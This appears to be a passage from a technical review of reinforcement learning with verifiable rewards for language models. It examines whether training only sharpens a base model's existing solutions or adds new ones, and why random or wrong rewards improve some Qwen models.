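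Other papers also report that the changes are small. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that RLVR mostly reorders tokens that were already plausible and rarely promotes very unlikely ones. According to *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), more than 86% of the positions where the base model was most uncertain remained among the most uncertain after training.

There is similar evidence in the weights. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) subtracted the base model's weights from the trained model's and split each matrix of differences into components of decreasing size. They kept only the largest component of each, scaled it up to the strength of the full change and added it to the base model. On average, the resulting model reached about 99% of the trained model's reasoning performance. The same procedure did not work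 for distillation or for supervised training on worked solutions.

### Borrowing a few decisions

Zhang, Lu and colleagues avoided the near-circular design of the token swap by letting the base model sample at random. Their procedure, RL-Replace, writes a response as follows:

1. The base model and the trained model both read the problem and everything written so far.
2. The program compares the token that each model ranks first.
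3. If the two tokens differ, the program writes the trained model's token. If they are the same, it samples the next token from the base model, which may turn out to be a different one.
4. Both models read the extended text, and the process repeats until the response ends.

On the 120 AIME problems, Qwen3-4B had a pass@1 of 10.0% before training and 19.3% after it. RL-Replace, which took only about 4% of its tokens from the trained model and the rest from the base model, reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. The trained model's tokens also nearly doubled the average length of the base model's responses, because each one changed the text from which the base model continued.

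The first borrowed token was always "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Zhang, Lu and colleagues therefore forced the base model to begin with that word, with no other help. Pass@1 rose to 13.2%, an increase equal to 35% of the gain from training. The word provides almost no mathematical information, so this part of the gain must come from abilities that the base model already had but did not normally use.

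The later tokens contributed more, adding 5.2 points to what the opening achieved. Most were ordinary words, and only a small share were pauses such as "Wait". Their placement also mattered. When the researchers inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule, accuracy fell to 4.5%. When they located the disagreements as before but inserted the base model's top token, accuracy was 14.7%, well below that of RL-Replace. The trained model's choices therefore improve accuracy beyond what more decisive sampling from the base model achieves.

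A test called power sampling supports the same point. It raises the probability of each complete response to the fourth power, so that a response twice as probable as another becomes sixteen times as probable. This sharpens the base model's distribution directly, without any reward. On MATH-500, it recovered about 18% of the gain for Qwen3-4B, and on AIME it gave no consistent improvement. The sampler may be partly responsible, since the share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. But the result also fits the theory that RLVR reinforces whatever earns the reward, which is not necessarily what the base model already assigns the highest probability.

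RL-Replace also solved more problems than the trained model at 256 attempts, 67.5% against 61.4%. Its lead over the base model's 61.6% was within the margin of error. The decisions that training adds can apparently improve accuracy without the usual loss of variety. Zhang, Lu and colleagues caution that this result does not show whether training created new reasoning paths, because the hybrid is neither the base model nor the trained model.

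Changes to the probabilities of individual tokens can add up to a solution that the base model would almost never write. Suppose a solution depends on ten choices, and the base model makes each of them correctly 20% of the time. It will get all ten right about once in ten million attempts. If training raises each probability to 90%, the model will succeed in about 35% of attempts. Every token that training promoted was already a plausible option for the base model, but the full solution would not have appeared in any realistic number of samples. Token-level evidence is therefore stronger support for the claim that training sharpens individual steps than for the claim that it sharpens whole solutions.

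### Steering the base model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked whether a base model can already carry out operations such as checking a result or backtracking, and only needs to learn when to use them. They studied nine pairs of base and trained models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four of the trained models came from RLVR alone, four from distillation, and one, QwQ-32B, from a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning.

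The method has three stages:

1. **Finding the operations.** The trained model solves problems, and the researchers record its internal activations, the numbers passing between its layers, averaged over each sentence. A small network called a sparse autoencoder sorts the sentences into 5 to 15 categories, which turn out to correspond to recognisable reasoning operations.
2. **Learning to trigger them in the base model.** For each category, the researchers train a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers that they add to the base model's activations. They adjust the vectors so that, where the two models disagree about the next token, the base model becomes more likely to produce the trained model's choice.
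3. **Combining the two.** The base model writes the response. Where its next token matches the trained model's, nothing changes. Where they differ, the autoencoder classifies the trained model's current state, and the program adds the vector for that category to the base model, which then produces the token.

The hybrids leave the base model's weights unchanged. On three sets of mathematics problems, they recovered an average of 76% of the accuracy gap for the four models trained only with RLVR, while steering about 5% to 12% of tokens. For the distilled models, the paper reports that they recovered 11% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RLVR mainly teaches a model when to use operations it already has, while distillation teaches new ones.

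For the RLVR models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the hybrids recovered 88% and 94% of the gap on school word problems, but only about 50% to 60% on the two harder sets. The 11% average for distilled models matches an average that includes QwQ-32B, and the four distilled models alone average about 8%. Recovery for distilled models was higher when the base model was larger, reaching 32% at most.

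Control experiments rule out some simple explanations. Recovery fell to between 20% and 28% when the category was chosen at random, and the hybrid did worse than the unassisted base model when it used random vectors of the same size. A handful of fixed vectors also cannot contain the answers to hundreds of problems.

However, the hybrid gets a lot of help from the trained model, which processes the text at every step and determines when to intervene and which operation to trigger. The vectors were also trained using the trained model's tokens as targets. The experiment therefore shows that the base model can carry out much of the reasoning when the trained model directs it, but not that it could have found the solutions alone. Venhoff and colleagues also note that the low figure for distilled models might reflect a limit of their vectors rather than a real difference in what the models learned.

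### What sharpening implies for shortcuts

The sampling, token and steering experiments are good evidence that, in open models of up to 32 billion parameters, much of what RLVR adds is better selection among things the base model could already do. Those things include recalling a leaked answer, guessing within a plausible range and making errors that cancel out, so evidence of sharpening does not establish whether the solutions that became more probable are sound.

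Suppose a base model answers each problem correctly 20% of the time, half of those times by sound reasoning and half by a shortcut. Training raises its accuracy to 80%. In one outcome, sound reasoning accounts for 75 of those 80 points, and in another for only 25. Both outcomes are sharpening, and both give the same pass@k at every k. Even CoT-pass@k is nearly the same for both at 256 attempts, because each model will almost certainly have produced at least one sound solution by then. Reliance on a shortcut depends on how often the model uses it, which scores at large k don't measure.

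Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training on Qwen2.5-32B and used a judge to track what share of the model's correct answers also had sound reasoning. That share rose from the first steps onward, for both easy and hard training problems. This is the best evidence here that training can favour soundness without rewarding it directly. But after 180 steps, when the model answered most easy problems correctly nearly every time, the judge still found flawed reasoning in a substantial fraction of its responses. The reward can no longer correct those flaws once every answer in a group is right.

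The loss of coverage at large k is just as ambiguous. A fall in pass@256 could mean that training has made the model worse at hard problems by removing rare but sound derivations, or that it has removed a bad habit of guessing, which sometimes produced the right answer by luck. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that some of the lost solutions on AIME were of little value, while hand checks by Yue and colleagues suggest that others were sound.

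If training mostly reorders options the base model already had, a shortcut that disappears from a trained model's responses may only have become unlikely. In Qwen3-4B, forcing one word produced a third of the gain from training. A change of wording might bring back a suppressed shortcut just as easily, although none of these experiments tested this.

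## Has training produced solutions the base model lacked?

Most of the evidence for sharpening comes from mathematics benchmarks on which the base model already solves most of the problems when given a few hundred attempts, so training has little room to add anything. Several groups have instead tested models on tasks that the base model usually fails even with many attempts. On some of these tasks, the trained model's lead grows with the number of attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found with pass@k.

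### Combining two known skills

The clearest positive result comes from an artificial task. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model 25 functions that transform strings, then tested whether RLVR could teach it to apply one function to the output of another. For example, one function removes repeated adjacent letters, turning "tiheass" into "tiheas", and another removes vowels, turning "tiheas" into "ths".

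In the first stage, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the definition of a function and had it predict the function's output. They kept the correct responses, deleted the definitions from the prompts and trained the model on the resulting examples, about 116,000 in total. The model therefore had to memorize what each function does. In the second stage, the definitions stayed hidden and the model was trained on problems such as func_2(func_16(x)), with a reward that depended only on the final string.

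Several controls guard against contamination. The functions have meaningless names, so the model could not have learned what func_16 does in pretraining. The second stage used only some of the functions and the tests combined the others, so the model could not have memorised the pairs. Yuan and colleagues also chose Llama because earlier work had found it cleaner for such experiments.

The researchers compared three versions of the second stage. Two used RLVR, one on single functions and the other on pairs. The third used several rounds of rejection fine-tuning on pairs, a supervised method in which the model answers the problems, the researchers discard the wrong responses, and the model learns to imitate the rest.

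| Second-stage training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RLVR on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The model trained on single functions solved about 90% of single-function problems. If it could combine functions freely, with independent errors, it should have solved about 81% of the pairs and 73% of the triples. It therefore knew the functions but did not combine them. The errors on three-function problems, as classified by Gemini-2.5-Pro, support this. Without RLVR on pairs, more than half of the responses ignored the combination, and over 35% misunderstood its structure. After RLVR on pairs, no response ignored it, and most of the remaining errors occurred within a single function.

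On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead also grew with more attempts. After practising on single functions and pairs, it led the model from the first stage by 4 points at one attempt and by about 25 points at 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, the gap shrank as attempts increased. The same training run therefore looks like sharpening when tested on easy problems but like a new ability when tested on hard ones.

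Even if the trained model's lead over the base model widens with more attempts, the base model may still have been able to produce the same solutions. Suppose training raises the chance of solving each problem from 0.01% to 0.1% per attempt. The two models score almost the same with one attempt per problem, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solves about 10% of the problems and the trained model about 64%. In these experiments, a "new" solution is one that was practically unreachable before training and reachable afterward.

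RLVR on pairs may have achieved part of its gain by restoring an ability that the experiment itself had suppressed. Llama's pretraining data presumably included plenty of nested function calls in ordinary code. The first stage then trained the model on a large set of problems with exactly one function each, which may have taught it to stop after one.

A transfer test suggests that the model learned something that applies beyond string problems. Yuan and colleagues gave some models basic training in Countdown, the arithmetic task described earlier, but no reinforcement learning on it. RLVR on string problems, including pairs of functions, raised these models' accuracy on three-number Countdown problems from about 17% to 35%. With RLVR on single string functions, accuracy reached only about 20%, and a model without the basic Countdown training failed completely. Practice in combining skills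 seems to carry over, but only to skills the model already has.

Rejection fine-tuning trains a model on its own successes, so its failure here does not mean that supervised training on well-chosen worked solutions would fail too. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* found a similar split in a small artificial grammar, where researchers could check every step. RLVR solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more samples, while rejection fine-tuning improved early and then stalled. Rejection fine-tuning produced many invalid shortcut steps, whereas RLVR concentrated on valid, reusable ones.

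### What the training problems have to demand

Training on separate skills rarely teaches a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on individual mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, yet in almost all cases failed problems that required two together. Yuan and colleagues reply that this training never rewarded combining skills, and their own run on single functions also failed to teach combination. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also helps with the individual skills, but training on the individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

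Applying RLVR to combined problems does not always teach a model to solve them. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic modulo 11, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers. They started with worked solutions, then applied RLVR to chains of three to five linked problems. RLVR produced large gains on these chains when the worked solutions included chains of two problems, but none when they included only single problems, even though the model could solve each part.

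Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this is in tension with the string experiment. The starting difficulty may explain the tension. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, the easiest combination, which their model could sometimes solve. A model that has never linked two problems will seldom get a chain of three to five right by chance, so training may have had almost nothing to reward. The arithmetic model was also much smaller and was trained on 1,024 prompts instead of 50,000.

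Difficulty may not be the only factor. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand also found that reinforcement learning could maintain but not deepen the ability to combine functions. Their experiments used programs that transform coloured grids and models of up to 32 billion parameters. In these experiments, the ability came from the supervised examples. A handful of examples that could not be reduced to something simpler was enough, while ten times as many examples that allowed a shortcut had no effect.

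Where training does teach new combinations, it teaches some more readily than others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each Countdown solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After RLVR, models could handle more numbers and different tree shapes than they had seen in training. The models mastered shallow, balanced trees first and stayed unreliable on some lopsided trees of the same depth. Average accuracy can therefore rise while a model still gets some combinations wrong.

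### Unfamiliar puzzles and dependent searches

Artificial tasks make it easy to control what the base model knows, but results on them may not hold for ordinary problems. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, collected problems in six domains and trained the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time. The models improved readily at mathematics, code and science even when trained on another domain. They improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, predicting what a program does, and answering questions about tables only when trained on the same domain.

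If training on other domains improves a skill, the model probably had that skill already. Cheng and colleagues therefore interpret the gains in mathematics, code and science mainly as drawing out existing abilities, and the gains in the other three domains as more likely to be learning. A pass@k comparison supports this interpretation for at least one task, Zebra puzzles, in which the solver combines clues about position and identity to fill in a grid. Their fully trained 7- and 32-billion-parameter models both solved puzzles that their base models could not. On other tasks, the result varied with the task, the model's size and the sampling settings. The link to pretraining exposure is also partly guesswork, because Alibaba has not released Qwen's pretraining data and outsiders cannot check how many Zebra puzzles it contains.

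Models that can search for information offer another test, because some questions require searches that depend on earlier results. For example, a model has to identify a film's director before it can search for the director's nationality. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions, half requiring such dependent searches and half requiring two independent ones. For comparison, they trained another copy to imitate expert solutions to the same questions. They gave each model 64 attempts at each test problem, with 100 problems of each kind and up to five rounds of interaction per attempt.

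| Test problems | Solved by base model | Solved after RLVR | Gained / lost through RLVR | Solved after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 / 3 | 89 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 / 1 | 85 |
| Two dependent searches | 77 | 81 | 5 / 1 | 73 |

On tasks that need dependent searches, the base model and the RLVR-trained model were nearly tied at the smallest numbers of attempts, but the trained model's lead grew to 4 points at 64 attempts. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the model could do, specifically on these tasks.

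The sample is small for that conclusion. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as five problems gained and one lost would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The net gain was just as large for independent searches, so the comparison with the base model gives little reason to think that dependence explains the gain. The evidence for a difference between RLVR and imitation is stronger. Of the ten dependent-search problems that only one of the two trained models could solve, the RLVR model could solve nine. If those models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

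Even this expansion seems to have come from existing behaviour. According to Zhai and colleagues, training shifted the model towards strategies it already used, and mainly improved how it combined the information it found rather than what it searched for.

### Early and late in training

Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied RLVR to a base model with a trillion parameters, about 63 billion of them active at a time. After 3,600 steps it scored 89.1% on AIME 2024, while a 104-billion-parameter model from the same family reached 71.7% after 5,200 steps. To see whether training expanded what the larger model could solve, they tracked pass@1024, which rose early in training and then levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. They describe this as a discovery phase followed by a sharpening phase.

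The rise in pass@1024 is hard to reconcile with the idea that training only sharpens, but "discovery" may be too strong a word. The base model rarely wrote out its reasoning step by step, and the limit on response length rose gradually during training from about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. Some of the early gain may therefore come from learning to reason at length and finish with an answer the program could score. The later plateau is also ambiguous, because scores would level off if the benchmark had few unsolved problems left. Tang and colleagues do not think that training went beyond pretraining in any deep sense. They write that reinforcement learning "cannot magically invent" a proof technique that pretraining did not include.

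Yao and colleagues put the two phases in the opposite order. In their theory, rare but better options gain probability only late in training, so the range of problems the model solves may shrink before it expands. They count an option as newly within reach when its probability rises above about 1/k.

The two accounts may describe different things. Yao and colleagues analyse a single choice among a few options, where a rare option becomes likely only later in training. The Ring-Zero curve is an average over a whole test, and a general habit such as writing out the reasoning can make many problems solvable at once. A model could learn that habit early and still take much longer to find an unusual solution to a particular problem, or never find one.

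The effect of RLVR also depends on the model's earlier training. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They applied GRPO to these copies either directly or after supervised training on worked solutions to the questions used for GRPO. On GSM8K, direct RLVR improved both pass@1 and pass@32. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, for example, it raised pass@1 from about 2% to 18%. When supervised training came first, it raised pass@32 considerably, and RLVR then lowered it slightly.

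Bansal and colleagues conclude that sharpening is largely an effect of the supervised stage, which leaves RLVR less to discover. But from 10 billion tokens of pretraining onwards, direct RLVR only matched the two-stage method on pass@32. The expansion therefore depends partly on whether it is measured from before or after the supervised stage, because that stage had already added much of what direct RLVR would have added.

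There are other reasons for caution. The researchers gave the base model eight worked examples in its prompt and the trained models none, so the comparison changes more than the training. The main results also leave out runs that started from the earliest copies and failed to improve. On the harder MATH problems, direct RLVR compared less favorably with supervised training until the researchers added 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining. That helped RLVR more than enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters did.

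A supervised stage also cannot explain all of the earlier evidence for sharpening, since Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments included models trained directly from Qwen2.5 base models. However, a base model whose mid-training included many worked solutions may behave like one that has been through a supervised stage.

### What allows training to go beyond the base model

Familiarity matters because it determines how much training can gain or lose. Zhou points out that the base model has little coverage to lose on problems outside its reach. This is why the same algorithm can narrow the gap on familiar mathematics and widen it on five nested string functions.

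Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, argue that training with short responses, a narrow set of problems and a reward of 0 or 1 mostly raises the probability of solutions the base model already produces. To go beyond these, they think training has to reward chaining basic skills, such as proposing an answer, checking it and revising it. They say this works best when the model is better at checking answers than at producing them. Longer chains then end in a correct answer more often, so training lengthens them until the model writes solutions that its base model would almost never have produced.

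The string experiment suggests that chaining matters more than the other conditions. Yuan and colleagues still saw the gap widen with a 0-or-1 reward, a single narrow task and a limit of 8,192 tokens, which is close to what Setlur and Kumar call short. Their problems did require chaining, at a level where the model sometimes succeeded.

Longer training helps only if the model can still learn something from the problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested this on problems where the model must find the starting number that led to a given result. One version of their model had learned from problems of two to five steps to undo the operations one by one. RLVR on more problems of that length lowered its accuracy on six- to nine-step problems from 38.9% to 25.6%, while RLVR on six- to nine-step problems raised it to 96.0%. But problems can also be too hard for the model to produce any correct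 rollouts, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the model then needs outside help, such as training on easier problems first.

Systems built with large-scale reinforcement learning have since helped to prove famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with the company's model Claude in November 2026, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, confirmed the proof. Such proofs show that the small-model results are not an upper limit, but they do not isolate what reinforcement learning contributed, because these systems also differ from the small models in size, pretraining and how people use them.

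The best evidence about shortcuts may come from another part of the modular arithmetic experiment. Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught one model only to work forwards through the operations, which suits problems that give the starting number but not those that ask for it. They taught another model to work both forwards and backwards, and it initially chose between the two methods at random. On six- to nine-step problems that ask for the starting number, RLVR left the forward-only model at 11% but raised the model that knew both methods from 27.1% to 94.1%. Within about 40 training steps, that model had learned which method to use for each kind of problem.

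Working forwards is a legitimate method, not a shortcut, but the same limit should apply to a model that depends on a shortcut. Such a model can drop the shortcut only if a better strategy appears in its rollouts or if it can build one from skills it already has.

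## Why do random or wrong rewards improve some models?

In June 2025, Shao and colleagues replaced the true reward with random rewards, rewards for wrong answers and other poor substitutes. Some models still improved, in a few cases nearly as much as with true rewards. This is unexpected if RLVR favours whichever approach earns the most reward, because a reward unrelated to correctness should then favour no approach. If the result holds, training can strengthen a habit that the reward does not favour.

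### Five rewards and ten models

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics. Shao and colleagues trained it with GRPO for 300 steps on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. Only the reward rule changed between runs. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | Which responses earned it | Gain on MATH-500 |
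|---|---|---|
| True | Those matching the answer key | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | Those matching the base model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Wrong label | Those matching the most common answer, using only problems where it was marked wrong | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | Each response with probability one half, whatever it contained | 21.4 |
| Format | Those with anything inside a box | 13.8 |

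The gain from coin-toss rewards is the strangest of these results. Most of a fairly accurate model's rewarded answers are right, but this doesn't explain the gain, because GRPO compares each rollout with its group and most of the penalised answers are right too. Reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001 eventually gave similar gains, although at 0.001 only about one in 63 groups of 16 rollouts contains any reward. A probability of zero changed nothing, as expected, because a group with identical rewards produces no update.

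The gains were much smaller on new problems. On AIME 2024, rewards based on coin tosses and wrong labels each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for true rewards. On AIME 2025, which was released after every model in the study, rewards other than the true one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each exam has only 30 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little. Shao and colleagues suggest that the newer questions are further from what the model learned in pretraining. Wu and colleagues and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) instead favour leaked test answers as the explanation.

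The other nine models were a smaller Qwen2.5-Math, two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, two versions of OLMo2 from the Allen Institute for AI, and four of Meta's Llama 3 models. Both general-purpose Qwen models improved with every reward, though less reliably with coin tosses. The OLMo2 models improved substantially only with true rewards. The Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse with spurious rewards. Shao and colleagues found the same divide between Qwen and the other models when they tried two published methods on all ten. Both methods train with very little correct-answer information, one by majority vote and the other on a single labelled problem. Shao and colleagues warn that much of the research on new rewards uses only Qwen models, which seem to improve with almost any reward.

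### A habit of writing code

To explain the divide, Shao and colleagues compared how the models write their solutions. When they asked Qwen2.5-Math-7B for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short Python program, then an output of 10.816653826391969, and then the correct answer, 3√13. The model had predicted the program's output without running it, a habit they call code reasoning.

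Before training, 65.0% of the model's MATH-500 answers used code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. (The paper also gives the second accuracy as 35.0%, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Rewards based on wrong labels, formatting or majority votes raised the share of answers using code to about 90% within 15 steps. Random rewards raised it more slowly, eventually to 95.6%.

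With true rewards, by contrast, code use rose sharply at first and then fell as the model became more accurate at reasoning in words. After 150 steps, 237 of the 500 answers used code, compared with 325 before training and 410 after training with coin-toss rewards. The true reward therefore improved reasoning in words and shifted answers towards it, as well as reinforcing the method the model already used most.

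Switching methods could account for roughly half of the coin-toss gain. If accuracy within each method stayed the same while code use rose from 65% to 95.6%, the overall score would rise from 49.4% to about 59.5%, which is about 10 of the observed 21.4 points. This estimate is crude, because the problems on which the model changes method may not be typical. Shao and colleagues also grouped the problems by the method the model used before and after training. Averaged over the rewards, problems on which it switched from words to code contributed 58.3% of the gain.

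Not every model is more accurate when it uses code. Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose version, used code in 92.2% of its answers, but 39.9% of those were correct, compared with 61.5% of its answers without code. Training on wrong labels made this model use code less often, and its gains came almost entirely from problems on which it switched from code to words. Unlike a random reward, a reward based on wrong labels evidently carries some information about which method works better.

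Forcing a model to use code gives more direct evidence than these correlations. When Shao and colleagues made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15.0 points without any training. The same opening lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 19.4 points and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6. Code probably accounts for some of the 15-point rise, but a paragraph of placeholder Latin in the prompt raised the same model's score by 19.4 points.

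They also tried withholding the reward from any response containing the word "python". Format rewards then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which fits the explanation that the gains came from code. Wrong labels still raised its MATH-500 score by as much as before, though they raised its scores on harder tests by less, so something other than code must account for the remaining gain. One possible cause is a drop in repetition, since the Qwen2.5-Math models tend to repeat themselves and a reward just for avoiding repetition also improved them.

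These experiments show that reinforcement learning can make a habit from pretraining almost universal in a model's answers, even when the reward doesn't depend on whether the habit works. They don't settle whether code reasoning is a shortcut, and they don't yet explain how random rewards could have this effect.

### How clipping could turn noise into a trend

The explanation that Shao and colleagues propose is clipping, the cap on how far one round of training can move a token's probability. GRPO collects a batch of rollouts and then usually updates the model several times before collecting more. During these updates, the software tracks the ratio r between a token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote the rollout. For a token in a response with advantage A, training maximises

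min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where clip replaces any r outside the range with the nearest end of it. The experiments used an ε of 0.2, so the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. A token in a rewarded response gets no further upward push once r passes 1.2. A token in a penalised response gets no further downward push once r falls below 0.8.

Under coin tosses the advantage averages zero, so without clipping the upward and downward pushes cancel on average. Clipping deletes some pushes but not their opposites. If μ is the average upward push, P(A > 0) · E[A | A > 0], then what remains on average is

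- a push of +μ when r is below 0.8,
- nothing when r is between 0.8 and 1.2,
- a push of −μ when r is above 1.2.

Clipping pulls each token back towards the probability it had at the start of the batch, but it affects likely and unlikely tokens differently because no probability can exceed 1. A token that starts at 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012, and above that the average push is downward. For a token that starts at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which it can never reach, so clipping never pushes it down but still pushes it up whenever it falls below 0.72. Over many batches, probability should therefore shift towards tokens that were already likely.

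This drift follows the model's existing habits, so whether it helps depends on how well those habits work. Qwen2.5-Math-7B usually writes code and does well with it. OLMo2-7B-SFT, a version of OLMo2 trained on worked examples, wrote code in 98.0% of its answers, but only 21.0% of those answers were right, compared with 40.0% of its answers without code. Most of the Llama models never wrote code, so the drift had no coding habit to strengthen.

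Shao and colleagues tested the idea by removing clipping in three ways. In one set of runs, they deleted it from the training objective. In the other two, they changed the batch sizes so that the model updated only once per batch, which means r is still 1 and clipping never applies. Coin-toss rewards with clipping raised both the average token probability and the use of code, but the researchers found no reliable improvement without clipping. The test is less conclusive because the single-update runs made only an eighth as many updates, and the runs with clipping deleted varied widely, with some reaching high accuracy by chance.

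In June 2025, Shao and colleagues proposed clipping as a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism for later work. In their February 2026 revision, they present clipping as the explanation.

### Gains without clipping

Between those two versions, Chen and colleagues challenged that explanation in their paper *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems with coin-toss rewards and nearly the same settings, repeating each experiment with different random seeds. Clipping was active on at most 0.2% of tokens. Models often improved without clipping, and some got worse with it. Results were also mixed under tighter clipping limits, with ε at 0.15 or 0.1, and the successful runs ended at about 70% accuracy at every limit.

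They also derived a bound showing that, with their run's settings, the ordinary part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This bound is weaker evidence than the experiments because it compares sizes and ignores direction. When rewards are coin tosses, the ordinary part averages zero, so most of it cancels over a long run, whereas a small correction that always points the same way accumulates. At a ratio of 17, the accumulated total of such a correction would match that of the ordinary part after about 17², or 290, updates. The true ratio may be far above 17, and the correction from clipping does not always point the same way, so this calculation doesn't show that clipping explains the improvement, only that the bound can't rule it out.

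Chance alone could produce a mixture of successes and failures among the unclipped runs, though these runs are harder to dismiss. Suppose the share of answers that use code drifts randomly, with no average trend, until the model either always or never writes code. If the share starts at 65%, it must reach 100% in 65% of runs for the average to stay the same. Based on the accuracies measured before training, those runs would gain 11.5 points and the rest would lose 21.4. Most runs would therefore look like successes even though the average gain would be zero.

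The dispute is therefore largely about how consistent the gains are. Shao and colleagues report consistent gains across seeds with clipping and no average gain without it, which would indicate a real trend. Chen and colleagues report failures with clipping and frequent gains without it. Differences in the prompt may contribute to the disagreement. Chen's group say the earlier experiments left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, but the prompt Shao's group list for this model includes it.

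### Confidence is not the cause either

A related idea is that random rewards help by making the model more confident. The usual measure is policy entropy, which is low when the model nearly always writes the same few responses. Several groups have improved models by reducing entropy directly, without checking any answers.

Chen and colleagues found that clipping reduces entropy when rewards are assigned by coin toss. Without clipping, entropy rose in the same model, yet accuracy still improved in many runs. When they replaced the training problems with harder ones from past AIME exams, entropy fell with clipping, but accuracy fluctuated without clearly improving. Becoming more confident is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to improve.

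Their mathematics explains why entropy can rise without clipping. For a model choosing between two options with probabilities β and 1 − β, the expected change in entropy from one small unclipped update has the opposite sign to

Φ = 1 + (1 − 2β) · log(β / (1 − β))

Φ is positive when β is between about 0.18 and 0.82, so random updates tend to make a fairly even choice more lopsided. Outside that range Φ is negative, and they tend to make a very lopsided choice more even. Chen and colleagues estimated the corresponding quantity for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 training problems and found it negative for 358 of them, which agrees with the rise in entropy they observed.

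Clipping is still useful because it helps keep training stable. When R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions, was trained with coin-toss rewards and no clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. At around step 150, the updates became enormous and its accuracy collapsed. The model also improved with clipping, by about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did.

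That result weakens the claim that only Qwen models benefit. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, also made early gains on the AIME problems when coin tosses determined its rewards. But both models had already learned to reason at length before this training, unlike the Llama models in the earlier study, so their gains provide little evidence about ordinary base models. The researchers also limited the distilled model's responses to 8,192 tokens, so part of its gain could come from finishing more answers within the limit. The experiment doesn't rule out leaked answers either, since the paper describes the Llama model's base and teacher as contaminated in one place and its family as uncontaminated in another.

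### Does a strong model simply lose less?

Chen and colleagues reject clipping and entropy as explanations and propose reward misalignment instead. They found that when rewards were assigned by coin toss, stronger models improved more often and had smoother training curves. They argue that random rewards do less damage to a model that is already mostly right because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by mistake.

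To make this precise, take a group of G rollouts, of which n_c are correct. Add up, over the correct rollouts only, each one's reward minus the group's average reward. The total measures how strongly training favours correct answers. With true rewards it is

n_c · (1 − n_c/G) = n_c(G − n_c)/G

The damage is this total minus the total when rewards are assigned by coin toss. Chen and colleagues prove that the damage has an expected value of n_c(G − n_c)/G and a variance one quarter as large.

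When coin tosses determine the rewards, a correct rollout has the same expected reward as its group, so the expected total advantage of the correct rollouts is zero. The expected damage therefore equals the total advantage that true rewards would have given them, for weak and strong models alike. The figures for a group of 16 show this pattern.

| Correct rollouts | Total with true rewards | Average total with coin tosses | Expected damage | Standard deviation of damage |
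|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The damage is also symmetric around half correct, so it is exactly the same for a model that gets 4 of 16 right as for one that gets 12 right. The formula therefore gives no general reason for strong models to do better than weak ones. It implies only that a model near either extreme has little signal to lose.

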